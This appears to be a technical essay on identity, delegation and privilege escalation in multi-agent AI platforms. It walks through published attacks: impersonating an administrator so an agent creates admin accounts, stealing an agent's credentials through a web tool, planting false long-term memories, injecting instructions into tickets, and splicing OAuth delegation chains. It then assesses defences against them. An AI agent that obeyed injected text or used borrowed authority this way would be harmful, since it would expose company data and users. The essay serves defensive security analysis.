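None of these five platforms requires every agent to carry the user's identity. When an agent runs without it, administrators don't have to set up every user in every service the agent reaches, and users don't get repeated requests for consent.

The extra steps also create more ways for legitimate requests to fail. Foundry lists eight common A2A authentication problems, four of which concern OAuth passthrough: missing permissions, no consent link, a failed sign-in and an expired refresh token. An agent that uses a shared identity can also fail, but fixing it restores it for every user.

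Testing also encourages shared identities. Gomez points out that a demonstration can work for its builder because the builder owns everything in it. Permission errors appear only when a colleague tries it. Using the builder's login removes those errors, whether or not the colleague should have access.

Excess authority is harder to notice because it doesn't usually interrupt anyone's work. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Run MCP tools as the signed-in user* announced an on-behalf-of option for Connector Namespace, an Azure integration feature, as an alternative to one shared connection with access to everything. A company whose agent already works through the shared connection may see no error prompting it to switch.

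## How does a low-privilege request become a high-privilege change?

An agent running under someone else's permissions enables escalation only when three conditions hold at once. First, a person with few permissions can get a request to the agent, directly or through other agents. Second, the credential at the end of the chain permits more than that person could do alone. Third, no service along the way compares the credential's permissions with the person's.

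In Dana's company, each part of the chain looks harmless. But if the records database checks only the records agent's permissions, Dana may be able to obtain any operation in this set:

P(records agent) − P(Dana)

The agent may perform these operations, but Dana may not. A review that examines one principal at a time will miss the problem, because no list of permissions gives Dana the right to change records. The reviewer also has to trace which agents can call which others.

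Some operations in the set are much more dangerous than others. If Dana gets a colleague's job title changed, Omar can change it back. But if the records agent assigns her Omar's role, P(Dana) grows to include his permissions. Even a database that correctly applies the requesting user's permissions would accept her later requests.

A service can fail to compare a change with the requester's permissions for three main reasons. Under borrowed authority, the service checks the permissions of someone who isn't making the request, such as the agent's builder. Under asserted identity, the service checks the requesting user's permissions, but the caller has only claimed to be that user. Under shared authority, many agents have the same broad permissions, so an attacker who controls one of them can reach the rest. Security researchers have demonstrated each of these on a major commercial platform.

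### Borrowed authority: Connected Agents in Copilot Studio

At its Build conference in 2025, Microsoft introduced Connected Agents, a Copilot Studio feature that lets one agent call another. A company that has built an agent for sending official email can reuse it instead of building the same tool again. Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents*, a post from a security company's research group, shows how an attacker could also use that email agent.

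In the demonstration, a customer-support agent has an email tool that runs under the agent owner's credentials, so that customers receive replies from the support address and not from whoever is using the agent. The owner publishes the agent with Connected Agents turned on. An attacker with access to the same environment, perhaps a departing employee, builds another agent, connects it to the support agent and invokes the email tool, which sends emails from the company's support address.

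The support agent's job was to send emails, and the mail service received a valid login, so the attacker didn't need hidden instructions or a stolen password. The agent ran with its builder's permissions, so the mail service checked whether the builder could use the mailbox, not whether the attacker could. Copilot Studio controlled who could connect an agent, but someone could pass that check without having permission to use the mailbox.

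Connected Agents was on by default for new agents. The post is less clear about who could make a connection. One passage describes the setting as exposing an agent to every other agent in the environment. Another describes the owner sharing the agent with someone who has "Editor" permissions, who can then connect their own agent to it. The number of potential attackers depends heavily on which description is right, since an agent may have far fewer editors than its environment has builders.

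The owner would have had trouble noticing. When another agent invoked the support agent, the invocation appeared only in the calling agent's activity log, which belongs to the attacker in this scenario, and not in the support agent's. Copilot Studio also had no page showing the owner which agents had connected to theirs. Zenity Labs sells a product that lists such connections, but the gap it describes doesn't depend on how good that product is.

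The attacker could let people outside the company use the chain by publishing the new agent with no login requirement. An anonymous visitor could then send official email through two agents, although neither the visitor nor the attacker had permission to use the mailbox.

All this was a proof of concept. The post reports no attack on a real company and includes no reply from Microsoft. Either Microsoft's optional block on builders' credentials or its planned check on credential oversharing would address the problem.

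Zenity Labs recommends turning Connected Agents off before publishing an agent, and never running sensitive tools under the owner's credentials. Turning the feature off stops an attacker from reaching the support agent through it. If the feature stays on but the tools no longer run under the owner's credentials, an attacker can still reach the agent but can't use the mailbox without having permission to use it themselves.

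The company still wants its replies to come from the support address. For employees, it can authorize named people to send from that address and have the mail service check their permission. Customers can't get that permission, so an agent that answers them has to use its own authority. The company can limit what the agent does with that authority, for example by letting its email tool send only to the customer who opened the ticket. An attacker could still misuse the tool, but not to send phishing emails to strangers.

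### Asserted identity: BodySnatcher in ServiceNow

ServiceNow, a cloud platform for IT support and other business processes, runs its agents by default as the user who invoked them. That rule gave the right answers for both Dana and Omar when the records database applied it. But in October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that a caller with no account could choose which user the platform treated them as. AppOmni named the attack BodySnatcher, and the vulnerability is listed as CVE-2025-12420.

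The flaw began in Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot, which can accept messages from outside programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. For each message, the platform must identify the program that sent it and the person the program is serving. A fixed secret can authenticate the program. A feature called auto-linking then matches the person to a ServiceNow account, so the chatbot acts with that account's permissions.

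ServiceNow added new connections of this kind so that outside AI agents could communicate with its own. They had two weaknesses:

- Every customer's system came with the same secret, so anyone who learned it could use it against any customer where the connections were active.
- Auto-linking asked only for an email address. It didn't require a password, a login through the company's identity provider or multi-factor authentication, which demands a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

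The secret alone gave a caller no special permissions, because the platform still treated them as an unauthenticated outsider. The permissions came from the email address, so anyone who had the secret and knew Omar's work address could have sent messages that the platform processed as Omar's. In the "speaks for" logic of the 1990s, a program that knew the secret could speak for every user, although no user had delegated anything to it.

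This impersonation was of limited use by itself. AppOmni describes how an attacker could have written to a company's support staff as a trusted colleague, but the staff's replies would have gone to an address the attacker didn't control.

AI agents made it far more serious. Costello found that an internal part of Virtual Agent would start any active agent that the supposed user was allowed to run, even if no one had deployed that agent to a chat channel, which was usually thought to be necessary. ServiceNow required a login at its A2A interface, the intended entrance for outside agents. But that interface put its requests into the same queue as the chatbot's, and the chatbot's entrance didn't require that login.

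One of the available agents, an example that ServiceNow shipped with the product, could create records in any table, including those that hold users and their roles. Costello impersonated an administrator and had the agent create a new account and give it the administrator role. Costello then reset the account's password and logged in with full access to the platform.

The agent's tool required approval before each change, but the agent asked the user it was working for, and the platform treated the attacker as that user. The agent's replies went elsewhere, so the attacker couldn't see the questions but could still approve the changes. An approval step helps against impersonation only if the approver has to prove their identity separately.

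#### Why the user-permissions rule didn't help

The platform compared each operation with the permissions of the user it had identified. If the caller claimed to be Omar, the rule that should have protected the records from an outsider became:

P(effective) = P(Omar)

This calculation ignores the real caller. Including the agent's permissions wouldn't have fixed that, because Omar and the agent could both create administrators, so the intersection P(Omar) ∩ P(agent) would still have contained that power. Both rules take the user's identity as given, so they are only as reliable as the evidence for it.

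An attacker who can choose which user to impersonate will choose an administrator, because this rule restricts an agent least when it acts for one. The platform processed the attacker's later messages under the impersonated account, so an investigator who relied on the recorded user would have started by investigating the wrong person.

BodySnatcher could have been stopped before any permission rule applied. AppOmni argues that multi-factor authentication during account linking would have broken the attack at the point of impersonation. An administrator can't add this check just by changing the field that specifies how accounts are linked, because the linking script also has to carry out the authentication. A signed token naming the user would also have worked if an authorization server had issued it only after the user signed in, because an attacker could not have produced one with the shared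 secret.

A stricter login page would have been much less useful, because an attacker with administrator permissions could have told the agent to allow direct logins or to open a new way into the system that didn't require a login.

#### Timeline, severity and fixes

AppOmni reported the flaw to ServiceNow on October 23, 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on October 30 and emailed its customers. The details became public in January 2026 in reports including *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026).

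ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, in the public vulnerability record (MITRE, 2026). It also classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges," which describes the overpowered example agent well but omits the failure to verify who was calling. Even without that agent, the caller could have impersonated a user.

ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the example agent. Customers who host the software themselves had to update Now Assist AI Agents to version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 and the Virtual Agent API to version 3.15.2 or 4.0.4.

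In mid-January 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed exploitation as "none" in MITRE's record. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* likewise reported that no one had yet seen an attack, but warned that unpatched systems remained at risk. The finding shows that the attack worked, but neither source reported its use outside the research.

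AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow agents, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to that time, a claim that is hard to test. More usefully, it warns that ServiceNow's fixes removed only one instance of the pattern. A company's own integrations can still link accounts by email address alone, and its employees can build agents as powerful as the one ServiceNow deleted. AppOmni therefore recommends reviewing agents before they go into use and disabling unused ones, since an active agent was reachable even if it had never been deployed to a channel. ServiceNow's governance tool flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

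### Shared authority: AgentCorruption on Amazon's AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs customers' AI agents on a platform called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. The platform gives each agent its own small virtual machine, which should keep a fault in one agent from spreading to another. Each agent also has an execution role, the set of AWS permissions its software uses. Until sometime in summer 2026, the default role undid much of the separation the virtual machines provided.

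On October 8, 2026, Zenity's researchers published an attack called *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026). They built a simple agent with a general-purpose tool for making web requests. Through an ordinary chat, they got the agent to retrieve the temporary credentials for its execution role and send them to an outside server. The program was supposed to hold the credentials and keep them from the model, but the tool could request almost any address, including that of the service that issued them. An agent with a tool for running system commands could be misled in the same way.

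The stolen credentials also worked outside AgentCore, on the researchers' own computer. How much an attacker could do with them depended on the role, and the default role covered every AgentCore resource in the same account and region. With it, the researchers could:

- list the other agents and download their software, including source code
- call internal agents that were never supposed to be public
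- read private conversations between those agents and their users
- change the agents' conversation histories and long-term memories
- retrieve API keys and OAuth secrets for connected services

It made little difference whether two agents shared one copy of this role or had separate copies, because each copy gave its holder power over both agents. AWS checked that the service account's credentials carried the necessary permissions and then allowed the operation. It didn't consider the person in the chat, who might have been an anonymous visitor with no AWS permissions.

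The stolen credentials expired within hours, but the memory permissions allowed an attack to last longer. The researchers added entries to other agents' long-term memories that told those agents to fetch instructions from an outside page before each answer. A familiar company agent would then be following an attacker's instructions while talking to an employee. Repairing this would require finding and deleting the false memories as well as replacing the credentials.

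#### AWS's changes and its objection

Cornelißen gives the following timeline, based on Zenity's account:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 25, 2025 | Zenity reports to AWS that agents can be led to disclose their credentials |
| January 12, 2026 | Zenity reports that the default role is too broad |
| February 14 | AWS requires a harder-to-abuse version of the service that issues credentials; newly deployed agents start with it |
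| February 25 | AWS tells Zenity that it is working on the cause; the role stays the same |
| April 12 | AWS closes the first report as "informative" |
| June 22 | Zenity tests again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| September 29 | Zenity finds that AWS has narrowed the role considerably |
| October 8 | Zenity publishes its findings |

By the end of September, the default role no longer let an agent call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS's main secrets store. Zenity doesn't know exactly when AWS made the change. Zenity had reported the role more than five months before its June test, which found all the permissions still in place.

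AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. A spokesperson told reporters that the research described "expected and documented behavior." AWS has a point, because customers could always write a narrower role for each agent, which would have confined the damage to that agent. But companies that haven't written their own roles use the default, and a developer trying out a first agent has little reason to examine its permissions over other agents that don't exist yet.

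Other researchers have criticized the same kind of default. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, examined a starter toolkit that sets up AgentCore agents automatically and described the execution role it creates as "a significant security risk," particularly for the stored memories of other agents. The problem also exists outside AWS. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported a finding that permission to edit one agent on Google's AI platform could lead to control of every other agent in the project.

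Limiting the role to one agent's own resources would have contained AgentCorruption. The attacker could still have stolen the credentials, but could have used them only to do what that agent was already allowed to do. A company can also check calls at the receiving agent. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes policies attached to an agent's runtime that control who can access it and under what conditions. A suitable policy could have kept a stolen role from calling an internal agent. The memories, software and stored secrets would have needed separate limits, because the attacker could reach them without calling the agent that used them.

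### OWASP's category for these attacks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, covers all three cases in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* under ASI03, "Identity and Privilege Abuse." According to Zealynx's *OWASP ASI03 Explained*, this category includes agents that share identities across users, tools that inherit excessive privileges, delegation chains that nobody audits, and systems that accept a local connection as proof of identity.

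PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* calls one of the category's patterns the "cross-agent confused deputy," and Connected Agents is a clear example. The category also covers false identities, which fits BodySnatcher, although PointGuard AI's example is a made-up persona called "Admin Helper," whereas Costello impersonated an existing user. AgentCorruption fits under inherited privileges that nobody has limited to a task.

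The neighboring category, ASI02, covers the misuse of legitimate tools. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the example of an invoice agent tricked into emailing out sensitive documents. AgentCorruption begins with the misuse of a web tool to fetch credentials and becomes an identity problem once the attacker has them. A company that looked only at the tool might block the web request but leave the role unchanged.

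The category is broad, so assigning an incident to ASI03 doesn't identify the repair. A check that would have stopped one of these attacks can be useless against another:

| Check | Connected Agents | BodySnatcher | AgentCorruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | Builder's permissions | Requesting user's permissions | Service account's permissions |
| Prove the user's identity | No effect on an insider with a genuine login | Stops it | No effect; the role's credentials were genuine |
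| Apply the requesting user's permissions | Stops anyone who may not use the mailbox | No effect; this rule was already in force | Stops it if memories and secrets also require a user's token |
| Restrict which agents may call | Stops unapproved agents | Fails if another entrance skips the restriction | Protects internal agents, but not their memories or secrets |
| Narrow each agent's permissions | Limits which emails the attacker can send | Prevents the agent from creating administrators, but not the impersonation | Confines the damage to one agent |

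PointGuard AI's list of defenses for ASI03 includes short-lived credentials limited to one task, and a separate authorization decision for each action. The time limit would have done little here, because AgentCore's credentials were already temporary and the altered memories outlasted them. Limiting credentials to the task would have helped much more, because reading another agent's conversations was not part of the task.

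Authorizing each action separately helps only if the decision considers the right person. In the Connected Agents demonstration, the mail service would have approved every email even if it had rechecked the owner's login each time.

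## Does acting on behalf of the user stop injected instructions?

Applying the requesting user's permissions limits the damage that an injected instruction can do, because the agent can't do anything the user couldn't. But it doesn't stop the agent from following the instruction, because the permission check doesn't depend on who wrote it. An employee with few permissions can therefore write an instruction, wait for an administrator's agent to read it, and have the agent act with the administrator's permissions.

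Suppose Dana creates a ticket about a slow laptop and adds a paragraph telling any agent that reads it to give her an administrator's role. The records database would refuse that request if she made it herself. When Omar later asks the triage agent to summarize the ticket, the agent's model reads Dana's paragraph and follows her instruction by calling the records agent, which calls the database.

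Every token in the chain is correct. The last one identifies Omar as the subject, the records agent as the current actor and the triage agent as the earlier actor. Omar started the request, both agents are working for him, and he is allowed to assign roles. The database makes the change, and the log shows that Omar promoted Dana.

A better check of the caller would have stopped BodySnatcher, which depended on a false identity, but it would not help here, since Omar really is the caller. The user-permissions rule still offers some protection, because Dana's paragraph would have achieved nothing if a colleague with the same permissions as hers had asked for the summary. But Dana can choose where to put her text, and administrators routinely read tickets.

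### The Now Assist experiment

Aaron Costello of AppOmni, who also found BodySnatcher, tested this kind of attack on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. The Hacker News reported the results in November 2025.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarized incident tickets. The other could read, create and update records in a group of tables that included tickets. Costello also created a user who could write tickets but couldn't read other people's. The attack then took four steps:

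1. The low-privilege user wrote a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it.
2. The administrator ran the first agent on that ticket, and its model followed the instructions.
3. The instructions called for work that the first agent couldn't do, so it recruited the second.
4. The second agent read a restricted ticket and copied its contents into the low-privilege user's ticket, where that user could read them.

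ServiceNow's agents could find each other by default when they shared a channel. This gave the injected instructions a more powerful tool, but it didn't change whose permissions applied. By default, both agents ran as the user who had invoked them, here the administrator. The administrator could read the restricted ticket and edit the other one, so the platform allowed both operations. The harm came from combining them, which moved restricted text into a ticket that someone without access to the original could read.

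In other tests, Costello got an agent to assign the administrator role to a malicious user and to email record contents out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

ServiceNow replied that the behavior was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. The platform did apply its identity rule as designed, and Costello also told The Hacker News that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. That makes the problem harder to fix than BodySnatcher, because the attack can succeed even when the platform follows its rule. AppOmni doesn't give a success rate, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works.

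### The author is missing from the intersection

Checking more of the chain doesn't necessarily help. The intersection formula includes the requesting user, each agent and the task, but not Dana, because she didn't call any agent. No token records that her words led to the call. If the company lets administrators assign roles through its agents, both agents' ceilings have to include that operation, and Dana's instruction passes the check.

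The task term, S(task), is the formula's best protection. When Omar asks for a summary, it limits the agent to reading the ticket, whatever Dana wrote. The protection is weaker when the task requires a change. If Omar had asked the agent to resolve the ticket, the grant might have allowed it to change records, and Dana's text could have influenced which record it changed and how.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that tamper with a task in this way. In one of its 90 cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorizes $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes a claim that $1,074.99 is due. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so a policy that permits refunds doesn't stop it from refunding the wrong amount.

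Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defense and 15.4% with Progent, which generates a policy for each task and checks the agent's calls against it. With one of the models, GLM-5, Progent blocked only 5 of the 64 harmful calls it received.

Zhang and colleagues count text as an injection if it is an attempt to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The buyer can explain why they want a refund but has no authority over the amount. Zhou and Zhang make a similar distinction for permissions. A company directory may supply the address of a recipient whom the user has already approved, but an instruction in a retrieved document to copy in somebody else is an attempt to expand the grant. In both accounts, an author's authority depends on the decision, so labeling Dana "trusted" or "untrusted" leaves out which decisions Dana has authority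 over.

### Counting everyone who influenced the run

Java's stack inspection had the same gap, because it didn't check the permissions of code that had already returned and left the stack. *Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) describes a trusted program that gets the name of a temporary file from an untrusted plug-in, then deletes that file. If the plug-in returns the name of the password file instead, stack inspection allows the program to delete it, because the plug-in has already finished.

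The triage agent behaves like the trusted program. It fetches Dana's text, and then it calls the records agent.

Abadi and Fournet propose history-based access control, which keeps a running set of current rights, R. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system removes any right that the code lacks:

R(new) = R(old) ∩ P(code)

The removed rights don't return automatically when the code finishes. For example, after a program calls a plug-in that can't delete files, the program can't delete them either. Its programmer can restore the lost rights with an explicit operation called Accept, but is responsible for checking the plug-in's answer first. Accept can't give the program more rights than it had before the call.

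The original design "keeps track of code execution but not data dependencies," so it would ignore a ticket that a program only reads. Extending the design to cover whoever wrote the ticket is an analogy, but a reasonable one for agents, because a ticket can direct an agent much as a plug-in's answer directs a program.

Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann accept that history-based control is safe but object that it may stop authorized code from running. This objection is stronger for agents because they read far more than they call.

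### Dana joins the intersection

Suppose the triage agent's ceiling, C(triage agent), includes changing records and assigning roles, so that Omar can do both through it. Considering only the callers, the operations available at the database are:

P(Omar) ∩ C(triage agent) ∩ P(records agent) ⊇ {change records, assign roles}

Once the agent has read Dana's ticket, her permissions join the intersection:

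P(Omar) ∩ C(triage agent) ∩ P(records agent) ∩ P(Dana) = ∅

Dana and the records agent have no permissions in common, so her instruction fails. Omar still gets his summary because he, Dana and the triage agent may all read her ticket, and the summary needs no other agent. The same rule would have stopped the Now Assist attack, since the author of the malicious ticket couldn't read the restricted one.

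| Omar's conversation | Callers only | Callers and author |
|---|---|---|
| Omar asks for a summary of Dana's ticket | Allows | Allows |
| The ticket's text tells the agent to promote Dana | Allows | Refuses |
| Omar then asks for a correction to a colleague's job title | Allows | Refuses |

The last row shows the drawback. Omar's second request has nothing to do with Dana, but her permissions still apply because her text is still in the model's input. To avoid this, Omar would have to start a new conversation that carried nothing over from the old one.

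Each additional author whose text the agent reads can only shrink its set of permissions. After the agent has read Dana's ticket, it can't open anyone else's, because Dana can't read them, so the overnight ticket sorting would stop at the second ticket. Reading a single web page would usually leave the agent with no permissions, because most web authors have none in the company.

The rule also defeats the purpose of a help desk, which is to let people ask for changes they can't make themselves. If Dana openly requests access to a shared folder and Omar agrees, the agent should be able to grant it. The company needs a counterpart to Accept that lets Omar adopt Dana's request as his own.

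### Asking a person to approve

AppOmni recommends running tools that change records or send email in supervised mode, so that the user reviews each action first. The attacker in BodySnatcher could answer the approval request, but in this attack the request would go to Omar himself, who would have good reason to question why a summary required a role assignment.

Omar might not stop to wonder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. In a more direct test, which the software company Hyrax relays from Anthropic, people shown dangerous commands caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

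Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic classifier, which caught 89% of the same commands. An administrator may also examine a role assignment more carefully than a programmer examines one more command. Even so, a control that misses most attacks when people are fresh is a poor last line of defense. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see, and infers that people read a whole plan more carefully than a single step.

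The agent could instead ask whether the user trusts the text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that lists ten jobs. Approving each action would take ten prompts, but endorsing the email as trustworthy takes only one. Endorsement is close to Accept and has the same weakness. If Omar endorses Dana's ticket without noticing her last paragraph, the agent treats that paragraph as trusted too.

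Either kind of prompt would work better if it showed where the request came from. A user is more likely to approve "Assign a role to Dana?" by mistake if the prompt doesn't note that the request came from Dana's own ticket. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where data came from but leave the design of such prompts to future work.

### Separating agents by duty

AppOmni also recommends dividing agents into teams that each do one job, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call one that changes records. In Dana's company, this would mean removing the triage agent's permission to call the records agent. Her instruction would then fail no matter how persuasive it was or how tired Omar was, but Omar could no longer go from a ticket to a change in one request.

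The separation has to be based on what tools can do in combination. An agent that can read and edit every ticket can copy a restricted ticket into Dana's without another agent's help.

Injected text can also pass from one agent to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system with one agent that read a database, another that sent messages, and an orchestrator that passed work to both. They asked it to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained planted instructions to email the data to an outside address.

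The first agent read the database but couldn't send email, and the second could send email but never read the database. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the second agent. That agent treated the whole message as instructions from its user and emailed the applicants' data to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent handled as untrusted became a trusted instruction for the next. A call from the triage agent to the records agent carries the same risk.

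### Tracking where text came from

All three agents in that experiment ran CaMeL, a defense that protects a single agent by dividing its work between two models. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. For Omar, the program would fetch the ticket, have it summarized and return the summary. A second model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and writes the summary. The planning model never sees Dana's paragraph, so the paragraph can't add a role assignment to the program. CaMeL also tracks the source of each value and can block a tool call that uses a value from the wrong source.

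Peters-Gill and colleagues extended this to chains of agents with multi-CaMeL, in which a message to another agent can't contain anything that came from a tool. The system sends those values separately, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read them.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attaches labels to everything the agent handles. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written a text, and combining two texts combines their lists:

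{Omar} ∪ {Dana} = {Omar, Dana}

This is the missing record of authors. Abadi and Fournet had already observed that a system can keep a growing list of origins and work out rights from it when needed, instead of maintaining a shrinking set of rights. Costa and colleagues, however, used only two integrity labels in their experiments, trusted and untrusted.

FIDES makes counting authors less restrictive by storing untrusted text in a variable. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, so Dana's ticket needn't restrict the rest of Omar's conversation. If the model must read the text, FIDES can block consequential actions from then on. It can also have a separate model answer a yes-or-no question about the text, which leaves an attacker very little room to insert instructions. Zhou and Zhang object that a single "yes" can still determine whether a confidential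 document leaves the company, so the source must have the authority to give that answer.

Confidentiality labels list who may read a text, and when texts are combined, only people allowed to read all of them may read the result. With a policy that always enforced these labels, FIDES would have blocked the copying of the restricted ticket in the Now Assist experiment, because the author of the destination ticket wasn't allowed to read the restricted one.

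#### Security and completed work

Researchers have since tested these ideas on newer models and harder attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested CaMeL on their tampering cases, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested it on another new set. In *Flowsh* (2026), Kim, Trampert and colleagues applied FIDES-like labels to an agent's command line and tested this approach against a worst case in which the attacker controls everything the model writes after reading the planted text.

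| Defense | Study | Successful attacks, without and with the defense | Tasks completed, without and with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues, 2025 | 152 and 0 | 84% and 50% |
| multi-CaMeL | Peters-Gill and colleagues, October 2026 | 12.9% and 0.0% | 24.8 points lower with it, in a separate test |
| CaMeL | Zhang and colleagues, November 2026 | 17.0% and 1.3% | 95.3% and 13.3% |
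| CaMeL | *The Devil is in the Context*, November 2026 | 17.5% and 2.5% | 27.5% with it |
| Flowsh, with no human approvals | Kim and colleagues, November 2026 | 100% and 0% | 94.1% and 58.8% |

The FIDES completion rates are averages over four groups of tasks with GPT-4o, an old model. With labels but no hidden variables, completion was lower, at 42%. On banking tasks, this setup cut completion from 98.8% to 37.5%, roughly what the calculation with Dana predicts for an agent that has to read before it acts.

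All the defenses stopped nearly every attack, but the loss of useful work varied widely. CaMeL did worst in Zhang and colleagues' test, where agents had to find amounts and recipients while they worked and CaMeL accepted such values only from trusted fields. Better models and better planning both reduce the loss. With the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, multi-CaMeL lowered completion by about 14 points instead of 24.8. When Kolluri and colleagues told the planning model which actions the policies would block, the share of tasks it finished without human help rose from 50.1% under FIDES to 59.1%.

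Newer models also resist more attacks on their own. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without any defense, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. The researchers caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might still succeed.

The hardest tasks for Flowsh combine untrusted text with confidential data, as Omar's would if he asked an agent to act on a ticket and a personnel record together. Without approvals, Flowsh completed 6 of 27 such runs (22.2%) and all 24 of the others. When a person could approve actions, it completed 21 of the 27.

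Tracking may therefore be most useful for deciding when to interrupt someone. Flowsh required 1.2 approvals per completed office task, compared with 6.7 for a setup that had to ask about every action it couldn't guarantee was safe. In 39 of 45 attacks, the first approval request concerned the attack, so a person wouldn't have already clicked through harmless prompts. But Kim and colleagues simulated an approver who never makes a mistake, and the people in Anthropic's test were far less reliable than that, even at the start of a session.

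Dana can also get around these defenses without making the agent change anything. Her paragraph could lead the model that reads the ticket to write a false summary in which her manager has approved an administrator's role for her. If Omar believes it and tells the agent to grant the role, the instruction is his own, and every check passes.

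## Can the last service check the chain, and did authority narrow along the way?

When a request reaches the records database through two agents, the database can check which agent is calling now. It may also need to know who delegated to whom before that, and whether each agent passed on no more authority than it received. In symbols, the rule about authority is:

Scope(i+1) ⊆ Scope(i)

Scope(i), the set of operations permitted at hop i, must be a subset of Scope(i−1). Enforcing this rule is called attenuation. The two sets may be equal, so an agent that passes on all the authority it received still obeys the rule.

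These checks need different evidence. Suppose Omar asks for a record change, and the database receives a token with the records agent as the current actor, the triage agent nested inside as the earlier actor, and permission to change records. An OAuth extension called DPoP makes a caller prove that it holds a particular private key, so the database can confirm that the records agent is calling. For the earlier hop, the database has only the authorization server's signed statement. It can't test the subset rule because the token contains the final scope but not the scope the triage agent received.

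*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026) reviewed about 80 standards, papers and industry documents and concluded that OAuth handles one hop of delegation well, but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of several hops. Several proposals now address this gap, partly because of an attack called chain splicing.

### Chain splicing

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya warned the IETF's OAuth working group that an attacker might combine steps from separate, valid delegations into a chain that never happened. The accompanying write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, traces the problem to the nested `act` claims, which are not individually signed.

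An attacker gets an honest authorization server to combine steps from different tokens, because the issuer signs each token as a whole and editing one directly would invalidate its signature. In token exchange, the server validates the user's subject token and the agent's actor token, but RFC 8693 doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same chain.

Suppose Dana's company also has a payroll agent that works only for Omar. An attacker takes over the triage agent, which holds a token with Dana as the subject and itself as the current actor. The attacker also obtains a credential for the payroll agent, perhaps from a shared log, and submits the two together. The server finds both valid and could issue a token containing:

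```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payroll-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "triage-agent" }
  }
}
```

According to this token, Dana's request went from the triage agent to the payroll agent. The payroll agent never took part, but the token's signature is genuine, so the next service has no basis for rejecting the token.

The attacker now has a token that combines Dana's permissions with the payroll agent's identity, which nobody approved. If a service shows users' salary details to the payroll agent but not to the triage agent, it would release Dana's. The rule that earlier actors are only informational doesn't prevent this, because the token lists the payroll agent as the current actor, which the service is supposed to consider. The attacker's gain is still limited, because anyone with the payroll agent's credential can already act as that agent, and the new token doesn't carry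 Omar's permissions.

Splicing also corrupts the record. Chhaya argues that identity data stops being merely informational once auditors rely on it, and that companies increasingly use the chain to check whether a person was involved or how many hops a request has taken. In one example, a routine software release appears to have delegated to an agent that can roll back production systems, even though that agent normally works only under emergency approval rules.

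The attack needs all of these conditions:

- The company uses nested act claims for chains of more than one hop.
- An agent that takes part in several chains is malicious or compromised.
- That agent can submit a user's token from one chain with an actor's credential from another.
- The authorization server doesn't check that the two belong together.
- A later service or an auditor uses the chain for more than a simple log.

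These conditions are plausible, but the write-up derives the attack from the text of RFC 8693 and reports no test against a working server. Chhaya told the mailing list that, as far as Chhaya knew, no mainstream authorization server validates the integrity of delegation chains, but this is one person's impression rather than a survey result.

### The replies on the mailing list

Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on the proposal for OAuth agents acting on behalf of users, agreed with Chhaya that RFC 8693 has a gap. Dissanayaka suggested that the server require:

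aud(subject token) = sub(actor token)

The user's token would then have to be intended for the agent about to act. In the example, the triage agent's token for Dana has the records agent as its audience, so the payroll agent's credential doesn't match and the exchange fails. The optional may_act field would also block the exchange if the token lists only the records agent as eligible to act.

Chhaya recommended using both checks, because an attacker can get around the audience check by requesting a new token. The compromised triage agent could request one for Dana with the payroll agent as its audience. If the server issues it, the fields match and the splice succeeds. The server therefore has to check, before issuing the token, whether the triage agent may delegate to the payroll agent for Dana.

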